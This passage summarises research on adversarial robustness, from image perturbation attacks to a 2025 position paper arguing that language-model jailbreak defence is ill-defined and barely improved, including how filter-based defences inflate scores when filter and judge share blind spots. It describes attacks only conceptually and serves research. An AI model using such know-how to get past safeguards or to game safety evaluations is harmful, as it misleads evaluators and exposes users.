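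The test still measures something that ordinary accuracy does not. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can beat people on ordinary images yet do no better than random guessing after changes that hardly affect people. Such a model must be relying on features that people do not use. They therefore regard robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. People do far better on the test than an undefended network, but they are not perfect. This is partly because some attacks produce invalid images, and people may also make mistakes when they see an image only briefly.

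Robustness to small changes is also necessary, but not sufficient, for some kinds of security. If an attacker can make any change that preserves an image's content, that includes small changes, so a model that fails against them cannot be robust to everything the attacker could do. A real attacker may not be able to find the small changes that work, however.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the well-defined problem of resisting image attacks within a distance limit remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and argue that language models have made matters worse. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because the developer wants the model never to produce certain harmful text, whatever the prompt. Researchers then have to decide which prompts count as attacks. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied may produce harmful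 text, but it reveals no new weakness.

Progress is also harder to measure. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies. Companies update models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. And attackers with a model's weights can retrain it, which the standard image test does not allow.

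Rando and colleagues also consider the opposing view that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones and should expect them to be harder. They accept that loosely defined attacks are worth demonstrating when the possible harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with exact rules. They argue that researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of securing language models against every possible prompt. They grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.
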